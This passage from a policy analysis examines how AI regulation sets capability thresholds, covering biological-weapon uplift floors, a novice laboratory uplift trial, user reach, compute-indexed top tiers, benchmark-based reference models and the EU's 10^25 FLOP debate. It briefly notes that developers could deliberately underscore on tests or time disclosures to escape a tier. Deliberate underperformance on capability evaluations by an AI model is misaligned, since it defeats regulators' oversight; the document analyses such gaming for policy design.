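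The EU's rules for general-purpose models offer little to replace the order's biological threshold, because specialised biological tools normally fall outside them. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but only for models already within those rules. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3. They also compared the model's abilities with seven steps from intending an attack to releasing a biological agent, and judged that it could plausibly make four of them easier. They call this a subjective judgement and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, so the premise of a biological floor is itself disputed.

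### Capability thresholds

The leading companies already have capability thresholds in their safety policies, and some of them look very much like hazard floors.

Anthropic defines two levels of dangerous capability for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with existing kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. CB-1 is the more natural floor, since the list of known weapons doesn't change when a better model comes out. CB-2 is closer to the unfamiliar dangers that a top tier is meant to cover. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, and applies them to cyberattacks as well as to biology.

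OpenAI's High level for biology usefully measures every model against a fixed baseline. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline moved forward as new models were released, the threshold would gradually cover fewer dangerous models. Once a dozen models could each help a novice, a thirteenth would add almost nothing to what was already available, so it could fall below the threshold even though it was just as capable as the others. It stays in scope because it is compared with the tools of 2021.

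The weak point is that companies write the thresholds and also decide when a model has reached them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named the tests whose results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.2 instead asks for a "compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reads this as putting the decision off until there is a particular model to judge. That can be defended, because a test chosen two years ago may be easy for a model that poses no real danger, but it means outsiders can't tell in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold.

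In 2025, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High level for biology, but treated the model as High as a precaution. A company can choose to do this, but a regulator would need a rule for doubtful cases, and developers would contest it.

A cyber threshold is harder to hold constant than a biological one, because defenders keep fixing the flaws that a model could exploit. If the threshold refers to attacks on well-defended systems, what a model must do to reach it changes with the defences, even if the wording stays the same.

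### Compute, capability and risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish compute, capability and risk thresholds. They too would use compute only as a first filter, while crossing a capability threshold should trigger safeguards, up to pausing a project. A risk threshold states how much harm, at what likelihood, society will accept. In principle it is the best basis for a decision, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to serve as that basis.

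Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues recommend working backwards from a number of this sort. A regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models the steps that lead from an ability to a harm, and then finds the level of ability at which the risk becomes too great. That level becomes the capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* writes the calculation as a sum over the end points of an attack tree, a diagram of the ways in which an attack could unfold. In simplified form, if Pr(ℓ) is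 the probability of reaching end point ℓ and H_ℓ is the harm done there, the expected harm is

E[H] = Σ Pr(ℓ) × H_ℓ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and that a successful attack kills a thousand people on average. The model then adds 10 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. If the regulator tolerates at most five added deaths a year, this model's ability is above the threshold.

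Each of those inputs is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to each, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also think companies have tended to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and to neglect how likely that is. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because the people who want to do harm may not have access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences.

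### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In the invented example, most of the result came from the increase from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Researchers call this increase uplift, and it is very hard to measure. They usually use written biology tests as a substitute, and leading models now outperform experts on many of them. But a novice with a good adviser may still make mistakes in the lab.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the most serious attempt so far to find out, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them. The researchers gave 77 participants, chosen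 at random, access to the internet and to the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 participants did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is well within chance.

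The models may still have helped. Participants who had them did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), though this too could be chance, and they had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

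The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would finish. At the rates they found, they had a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. All of them would have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

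The study's limits could make its result too high or too low. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so a participant who succeeded was still far from being able to do everything alone. But participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 percent of those with access to them never uploaded an image for advice. The models are also old by now. Two of the three companies released new ones before the eight weeks ended, and Hong and colleagues mention later systems built specifically for biology that make fewer errors. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

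The burden of proof determines whether the floor covers the models of mid-2025. If the floor applies only once somebody has proved that a model helps novices, those models fall outside it. If it applies until the developer has proved that a model doesn't help, they fall inside, because on its main measure this trial can't rule out that novices with a model succeed more than two and a half times as often. Whoever writes a capability floor therefore has to specify who carries the burden, and for a harm this grave it seems right to put it on the developer. Harmless models will then stay inside the floor if no large enough trial has been run.

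### Counting users

Some harms depend little on a model's peak capabilities. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues are concerned with models that influence what people read and believe. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side in politics, or gets climate science slightly wrong, hardly matters if a thousand people use it. If fifty million people do, the small effects may add up to a change in public opinion, even if the model is far from the frontier.

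They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. People who only read an article the model wrote don't count, since including them would put every internet user within reach of every major model. Each month, whoever makes the model available, whether or not they developed it, would report how many registered users had sent it more than a certain number of requests. Hosts whose users don't register would count IP addresses, and companies that sell API access would count their customers. The regulator would add up the reported counts for each model.

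Nobody else can do this counting. Downloads and press coverage measure fame, and surveys don't work because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model is answering them. Some people who use the same model in two places would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this double counting to be negligible.

The thresholds for reach are still mostly undefined. The AI Act has one in Annex XIII, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. For individual users, Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might begin to matter in the millions, and that hosts with some thousands of users should report, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. They also say the trigger should probably be adjusted to capture only the most widely used models. That would partly defeat the purpose of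 a fixed floor, because the threshold would move with the most popular models instead of the most capable ones. A model with five million users has the same influence on those users even if a rival has a hundred million.

Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider its harms almost certain to be happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are. Harms from reach and catastrophic harms also call for different duties. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does not reduce political bias, and counting users does not help with weapons, because one user is enough to cause harm. The study leaves out people who run a model privately on their own machines because they are too few to affect the totals, but they would be the most worrying users for a biological floor.

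So reach can justify a separate floor, with lighter duties aimed at bias and misinformation. Adding reach to a floor meant for weapons would bring in many more companies and could distract the regulator from the graver danger.

### Whether a floor should be permanent

A model trained today will have the same abilities in ten years, but the world around it will change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that the risk tier of a biological ability depends on its context. It rates protein design as a moderate concern in general and a leading one when the user can also have the designs synthesised. In the invented example above, the model added 20 expected deaths a year. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders well enough to stop nine attacks in ten, the figure would fall to 2, below the limit of 5, with no change in the model's abilities.

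There is a case for relaxing a floor as protections against the hazard improve. Besides setting a biological threshold, Biden's order told officials to draw up a framework for screening DNA orders, and good screening could in time have made the threshold less necessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that regulators might raise or abolish a threshold once adequate protections exist, or once models of a given size have proved safe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, suggests that the United Kingdom may have to make society better able to cope with widespread access to biological design tools if it wants their benefits.

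As algorithms improve, the same danger can arise from less compute, so a compute threshold has to fall to keep covering it. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise such thresholds quickly.

One could go further and let a floor move only in that direction. The best argument for this is that raising the threshold may do harm that can't be undone. If a regulator raises it because screening works, developers may release the parameters of models that were previously in scope. If a few DNA suppliers then drop their screening, or an attacker finds a way around it, lowering the threshold again won't undo those releases. Free access may also increase the number of people who attempt an attack. If the groups in the example went from ten to a hundred, the expected deaths would return to 20 even with the screening in place.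 Keeping a threshold too long creates some paperwork and delays some products, but the regulator can correct that later. Companies that would gain from a higher threshold will also press for one every year, while hardly anyone will lobby to keep the existing one.

If a floor can only tighten, every false alarm becomes permanent. Regulators will set some thresholds in the wrong place, since they are working with evidence like nine successes among 153 people. If they know they can never withdraw a threshold, they may hesitate to set one. Koessler and colleagues worry about locking in safety measures prematurely, and Hong and colleagues conclude from their trial that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models". Regulators also cannot promise that a threshold will be permanent. The order's biological threshold lasted less than fifteen months before a new president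 revoked it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the regulator fixes only the harm. "Helps a novice to make a known biological weapon" can stay in the law indefinitely. The compute threshold is used to find such models, so it should fall when a smaller model passes the same tests. The safeguards can loosen when the risk has fallen, even if the duty to notify and test remains.

Tightening and loosening can follow different procedures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a tool in American law that lets an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, and notes that agencies review their rules more reliably when the law sets a date. An agency could use the fast route to lower a threshold, but leave any relaxation to the scheduled review and require evidence that the defence works against people who have the model's help. Even then, it would be safer to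 relax the duties only for models whose developers still control access and can restore the safeguards if the screening fails.

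## The moving top tier: formulas and procedures for following the frontier

A top tier has to change whenever the frontier advances, while a hazard floor should change only when somebody learns something new about the hazard or the defences against it. The people who write a top tier must therefore decide how to locate the frontier and how far behind it a model can fall before the heavier duties end. Researchers and officials have suggested measuring from the largest training run, the trend in large runs, a chosen reference model, or the best model that anyone can download.

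### Distance from the largest run

The simplest rule divides the largest training run to date by a fixed factor:

T = F / 10^w

Here T is the threshold, F is the training compute of the largest run, and w is the window in orders of magnitude. With Grok 4 as the largest run, F is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a window of one gives T = 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A window of half an order of magnitude gives a threshold of about 1.6 × 10^26, and a window of two orders gives 5 × 10^24.

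*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the same window of one as Heim and Koessler's earlier example.

The window also determines how long a model stays in the top tier. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, a model that starts at the frontier leaves the tier after w / log10(g) years. At fivefold growth, that is about seventeen months for a window of 1, less than nine months for a window of 0.5, and nearly three years for a window of 2. A regulator who wants to watch each leading model for two years needs a window of about 1.4, which would currently put the threshold at 2 × 10^25.

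The hard part is finding F. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders work it out from the hardware:

C = N × H × L × U

Training compute is C = N × H × L × U, where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip, L is the length of the run, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in July 2024. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a 100-day run on that many chips at 40 percent utilisation would take about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20 and 60 percent. If only the utilisation is unknown, the estimate for this run ranges from 1.7 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold based on it has the same threefold uncertainty.

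A regulator who receives developers' own figures in confidence can do better, but publishing the threshold may reveal some of that information. If the window is public, anyone can multiply the threshold by ten to learn the size of the largest secret run. Rounding the threshold would make that estimate less precise.

Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could choose what to disclose to influence the threshold. Suppose a company has finished a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in secret. The threshold stays at 5 × 10^25, with the company's smaller rivals in the top tier, until it announces the run. The threshold then rises tenfold, and most of those rivals fall below it.

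Their other worry is that developers won't know where the threshold will be when a model is ready. This matters most near the top tier's lower edge. A run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold today, but at fivefold growth it would be below it in two and a half months, while large runs typically take two to six months. Developers would usually welcome this change, since a rising threshold only takes models out of the tier. They have more to fear from a downward correction. If the record run turns out to be half as large as believed, the threshold halves, and models that developers had planned to keep outside the top tier are now in it. Fixing each model's threshold on the day its training starts would solve this.

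### The trend instead of the record

A single unusual run can move the threshold a long way. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in frontier compute instead, which would be more robust. As a formula:

T = F0 × g^t / 10^w

F0 is the frontier at the starting date, g is the yearly growth factor, and t is the number of years since the start.

Over the past year, the two rules would have set very different thresholds. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and in July 2026 it was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of. A rule based on the largest known run would have kept the threshold at 5 × 10^25 for the whole year. A trend rule that started from Grok 4 and assumed fivefold annual growth would have raised it to 2.5 × 10^26 by July 2026. By December 2026 the trend rule's threshold would reach about 5 × 10^26, and Grok 4 would be about to leave the top tier.

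Outsiders can't tell which answer is better, because companies may have trained much larger models without saying so. If they have, the trend rule is closer to the truth. If the growth of training runs has slowed, the trend rule will soon leave the top tier empty. A regulator can guard against this by re-estimating the growth rate regularly and by never setting the threshold above, say, half of the largest run it knows about.

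Small errors in the growth rate also compound. Epoch AI puts the rate at four to six times a year. A threshold that starts at 5 × 10^25 would reach 8 × 10^26 after two years at the lower rate and 1.8 × 10^27 at the higher rate.

In return, developers can work out next year's threshold before they order chips. Erben and colleagues want regulators to publish non-binding projected ranges for this reason. A regulator that sets the threshold for six months at a time has to allow for frontier compute roughly doubling within each period.

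The same study also describes the aim as a number of models, with compute thresholds picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced. A regulator could turn that into a rule by setting T at the compute of the fifteenth-largest model. The regulator's workload would then stay about the same however fast the industry grew. But the count depends on what qualifies as a separate model. A company that released five versions of its flagship could fill five of the 15 places and push a competitor's model out.

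### A reference model

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), also written for the Joint Research Centre, does not use compute. It tries to make the AI Act's own definition of such capabilities measurable. The test is whether a model is as capable as a reference model that the regulator has chosen.

A demonstration used the scores of 33 models on four public tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. The third test was the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a mathematics test, and the fourth was HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

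They combined the scores with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. They interpret this sum, called the first principal component, as general capability. It accounted for 69 percent of the variation among the models, and the next two components for 18 and 6 percent. The formula is

S = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

where a, b, c and d are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH and HumanEval, each between 0 and 1. The weights differ partly because the models' scores are more spread out on some tests than on others. Once the scores are on a common scale, each test contributes between 23 and 26 percent, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way.

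The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. Its scores were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, so

S = 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98

or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Any model that scores at least this much has high-impact capabilities under the proposal. Nine of the 33 did, counting GPT-4o itself. Mistral Large missed by 0.05, a gap that another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed.

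The choice of reference matters far more than the weights. With o1-preview as the reference, which scored 2.79, only two of the 33 models would have qualified. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice for February 2025 and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the decision to the regulator.

Their results also show that compute and test scores can sort the same models differently. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, four times the EU's threshold, but scored only 0.52, compared with 1.83 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's developer reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. A compute rule using that threshold would have put only the weaker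 model in the top tier.

The ranking of the 33 models was fairly stable. When the researchers removed any one of the four tests, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, stayed above 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. A value of 0.91 means that about one pair of models in 22 swaps places. Such swaps hardly matter for a general ranking, but they could matter a good deal to the developer of a model near the threshold.

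Test scores also depend on how someone runs the test. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of room before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and present the table only as an illustration, but a regulator that made the same mistake would leave one of the models it most wanted to examine out of the top tier. A developer could also produce a low score on purpose. The proposal would forbid developers to train on the test questions, and the regulator's score would count if it was better than the developer's using the same method. The researchers also expect vanity to discourage deliberately low scores, since customers see them.

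To keep costs down, developers would run the cheapest tests first. In the illustrative version, a model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would be left out of the top tier without further tests. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 63 percent. If a test costs more than about $1,000 to run, or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and run, the regulator would pick a smaller sample of its questions.

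Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months. Updates are needed because the formula's score has a maximum. A model with perfect marks on all four tests scores 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. As models approach the maximum, the differences between their scores become hard to distinguish from noise, so the researchers would drop a test once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling.

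At each update, the researchers want the new threshold to fall between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it. Someone must therefore first judge which models belong to the group, because statistics alone can't settle that. The researchers also expect some models to lose their status as the threshold rises. Some of these may still be dangerous, because a model's general score is a poor guide to whether it can help with a particular weapon.

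### The best open-weight model

The US Commerce Department compared closed models with the best open-weight model in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send the parameters of certain closed models abroad if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

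If training compute stands in for power, the rule amounts to

T = max(10^26, O)

where O is the training compute of the most powerful open-weight model. With Llama 3.1 405B as that model, O is about 4 × 10^25, so the threshold stays at 10^26. If a developer then published the parameters of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would triple.

An open-weight index makes sense for export controls, because there is little point in stopping a company from shipping a model abroad when the recipient can download a better one for free. It makes much less sense for safety duties. If somebody published a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold would rise and developers of slightly weaker closed models would be exempt, even though their models might be able to do the same. OpenAI avoids this drift by measuring uplift against the tools of 2021. An open-weight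 index is useful mainly for duties meant to keep a capability scarce, such as protecting parameters against theft, which lose much of their value once the capability is public.

### How the four rules react

Each compute rule in the following table starts from the values above. The largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the window, for rules that have one, is one order of magnitude.

| Event | Largest run | Trend | Reference model | Best open-weight model |
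|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company announces a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Threshold jumps to 5 × 10^26 | Threshold hardly moves | No change until the regulator picks a new reference | No change unless the company publishes the parameters |
| Nobody exceeds 5 × 10^26 FLOP for two years | Threshold stays at 5 × 10^25 | Threshold reaches 1.25 × 10^27 and the tier is empty | Threshold can still rise if models improve by other means | Threshold rises only if a larger open model appears |
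| A rival matches the best model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Misses the rival | Misses the rival | Covers the rival | Misses the rival |

The last row describes the most serious weakness of any compute index. Adjusting the growth rate or the window more often doesn't remove it, because the index follows the wrong quantity.

### When the best model isn't the largest

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but Epoch AI judged that it had probably taken less training compute. OpenAI had found that additional reasoning training on a smaller base model gave better returns than another very large pre-training run.

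A compute index with a wide window would still work in a case like this. Since F is the largest run so far, a smaller successor doesn't lower it. With a window of one, the successor stays in the top tier if it uses at least a tenth as much compute as the record, while a window of 0.3 would require about half. The window determines how long models stay in the top tier, and a wide one also keeps the regulator from missing developers who reach the frontier with less compute, though it puts more ordinary models in the tier.

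Erben and colleagues describe a version of the problem that no reasonable window would fix. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with methods that use little compute, so capabilities would rise while total compute barely changed. When they wrote, they saw no sign of this, and they pointed to 31 large computing clusters under construction for 2025. But they noted that DeepSeek had spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on the later phases of training, which they would not have expected a year earlier.

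Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the language-model company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds more broadly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises for policymakers. She questions both the link between compute and capability and the link between capability and risk. Better data, later fine-tuning and the use of tools can make a model more capable with little or no additional training compute. How dangerous a capable model is depends on its training data, its developer's safety work and where people use it. In medicine and aviation, by contrast, thresholds such as a low birth weight have a clear and well-documented relationship to harm.

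Cohere cites small models that beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did better than Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. The primer suggests that more and more models may perform well while staying far below the thresholds. It also warns that thresholds could give developers an incentive to game them and could draw people working on AI safety away from existing harms.

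These examples show less than they seem to, because they compare parameter counts and leave out training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data uses as much compute as one with 120 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Several of the comparisons also set a new model against an older one. They show that the same compute produces more ability every year, which is good evidence against a fixed threshold but weaker evidence against a frontier-indexed one, because that compares models with their contemporaries. Cohere itself suggests dynamic thresholds as a remedy, along with other measures of risk and clearer rules for counting compute.

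Erben and colleagues accept much of the criticism, agreeing that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened and that compute is a poor guide to how well a model does on any single task. However, an analysis of 231 language models shows that models trained with more compute predict text with fewer errors, and developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build bigger models instead of cheaper ones. Since regulators can also estimate compute in advance, Erben and colleagues call it the best available proxy. They recommend it for finding frontier models, but not for tracking a fixed level of capability over time.

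That seems a fair answer for the top tier but a poor one for anything else. Hooker's second point, that capability isn't the same as risk, still applies to every rule described above, including the one based on test scores. This is acceptable in a top tier if the first duty it imposes is to examine the model, but not if the tier is the only protection against a known hazard.

### Automatic indexing or official review

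A legislature can write one of these formulas into the law so that the threshold moves automatically, or it can give officials the power to change the threshold. Erben and colleagues compare automatic indexing with scheduled reviews and continuous assessment by an expert body.

An automatic rule needs no meeting and leaves lobbyists little to influence once it is law. But it can't account for anything outside the formula, such as a sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency. A scheduled review can, but developers know when it is coming. A company that finishes a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in May, and expects officials to raise the threshold to 10^26 in July, may wait until then to put the model on the market. Continuous assessment reacts fastest, but it requires permanent staff who understand the technology, and it leaves developers less certain about when the threshold will change.

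The study tentatively favours continuous assessment by a dedicated regulator, with reviews twice a year and an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. The EU has some of the necessary institutions, including the AI Office and a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. The panel has begun to meet regularly, most recently on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

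The EU also has the legal power to update its threshold. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects the state of the art, and to add to the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, which changes certain details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, normally have three months to object.

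Under this arrangement, the Commission decides whether to start updating the threshold. There is no set date for an update, and Article 51(3) sets no limit on how far the threshold may fall behind the frontier. People could also argue at length about whether an update is "necessary".

### The dispute over 10^25

Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The number of models it would cover was uncertain, and their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Kumar and Manning had also published a forecast in April 2025. Even a few hundred models would be a lot for an evaluation unit of 36 people.

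Their reasons don't all favor raising the threshold, though. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to cover a constant level of capability. There are two reasons to raise it. Society may learn to live with a capability, perhaps because other AI models help defend against it, and a regulator can properly examine only a limited number of models.

No single compute threshold can stay at the same distance from the frontier and also keep covering the same capability for long, and even an expert review procedure cannot change that. Suppose that frontier compute grows fivefold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found in image recognition. A regulator who starts at 10^25 would have to raise the threshold to 5 × 10^25 after a year to keep its distance from the frontier, but lower it to 4 × 10^24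 to keep covering the same capability. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 12.5 after one year and more than 150 after two.

Erben and colleagues ask the Commission whether the aim is to learn what is coming or to cover every model at a particular level of capability. Their own advice follows from the first aim. They expect capabilities that appear at the frontier to become available with less compute later, and they would deal with this through other kinds of regulation, lowering the threshold only as a last resort. They point out that a lower threshold would cover many old systems, and the regulator might then have to add conditions such as a cut-off date for when the model was developed. They don't say in detail what the other regulation should be, but in a combined scheme it would be the hazard floor.

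Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only for a while. Grok 4 used five times that amount, so the window between the new threshold and the largest run would be 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would be fifty times the new threshold after seventeen months, just as it is fifty times 10^25 today. The twice-yearly reviews are therefore the more important half of the advice. Had the Commission started at 10^25 in mid-2024 and doubled the threshold every six months, it would have reached 1.6 × 10^26 by mid-2026 without any single dramatic decision.

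Reviewers would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and what researchers have learned about algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is expensive to measure at the scale of frontier models, so one question in the study is whether the enforcement authorities could pay for their own experiments. The study also suggests that the threshold is probably too low if examinations keep finding that the models just above it are harmless.

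Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A government that wants to help domestic firms and a scientist who wants regulators to focus on the most dangerous models can both support a higher threshold, even if they agree on little else. They would probably disagree about a floor beneath it, since that would bring back some of the burden the governments want to remove.

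In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 September. According to Bertuzzi, it preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. It did so, and the Omnibus left the 10^25 threshold unchanged a year later.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. But the Commission had given the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. If that order holds, the Commission will work on the crudest part of the classification before the criteria that could correct it.

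Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed itself. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. He called the issue an early test of whether the EU can keep its rules current and still give companies some legal certainty.

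The Commission appears not to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold by late November 2026. Uuk's summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting covers a review of technological developments, testing frameworks for autonomous vehicles and new rules of procedure, but no change to the threshold. An unpublished draft may exist. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in December, the objection period means it would not normally take effect before March 2027.

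There are good reasons to wait, but waiting lowers the threshold relative to the frontier. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, and its first requests for information may show which models near the threshold deserve attention. A company that has just built a compliance programme might also resent a change that makes the programme unnecessary. But at fivefold annual growth, a sixteen-month delay has the same effect as cutting the threshold by a factor of more than eight.

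A legislature could reverse the default by having the threshold rise on fixed dates under a published formula, unless the regulator blocks or changes an increase and gives its reasons. The top tier would then stay small even if officials did nothing. But older models would also leave the tier without review, which is reasonable only if another rule still covers those that can cause serious harm.

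## Multi-tier designs from policy groups and American lawmakers

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that put the newest AI models and older dangerous ones in the same tier. Most other designs rely on fixed thresholds, often several.

### Dangerous, or close to the frontier

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the bill, which would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems by how much concern they raise. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, quotes its definitions and goes through its duties section by section. It has four levels:

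- Low concern: the final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. The developer has no duties.
- Medium concern: the run used at least 10^24 FLOP. The developer registers a training plan and tests the system every month.
- High concern: the system has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or its capabilities are "at or very near the frontier". The developer needs permits.
- Extremely high concern: the agency would have a year to define this level and 30 months to write the rules for deployment.

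The third level is a combined scheme because its definition joins two criteria with "or". A model with a dangerous capability stays there however far it falls behind the leaders, and a new leading model belongs there even before anyone has found anything wrong with it. The bill includes the leading models on the grounds that they pose threats nobody fully understands yet, which is the unexpected capabilities problem that Anderljung and colleagues describe.

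The company in the earlier example, which plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would probably start with a medium-concern model, because it would use a seventeenth of Grok 4's compute. It would tell the agency who was training the model, where and for what purpose, and the maximum compute it would use. If the model scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmarks in a monthly test, it would count as high-concern, and the company would have to stop training and report. The company would then need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the parameters and deployment. Three randomly chosen judges would have 60 days to decide on each application, and any substantial change to the model would require a new application.

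The 80 percent score would work as a hazard floor if the benchmark tested skills needed for a weapon, because the score would continue to indicate the same hazard. If the benchmark tested general ability, ordinary models would reach 80 percent within a few years, and the agency would have to process permits for all of them.

The bill has two bigger gaps. First, it provisionally treats every system below 10^24 FLOP as low-concern, without requiring anyone to test those systems. The downloadable version of the protein-design model ESM3 used roughly 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, far below that threshold. Second, the bill has a grandfather clause for existing systems. This may be fair to developers who released a model before the law existed, but it exempts old and dangerous models from a rule that otherwise suits them well.

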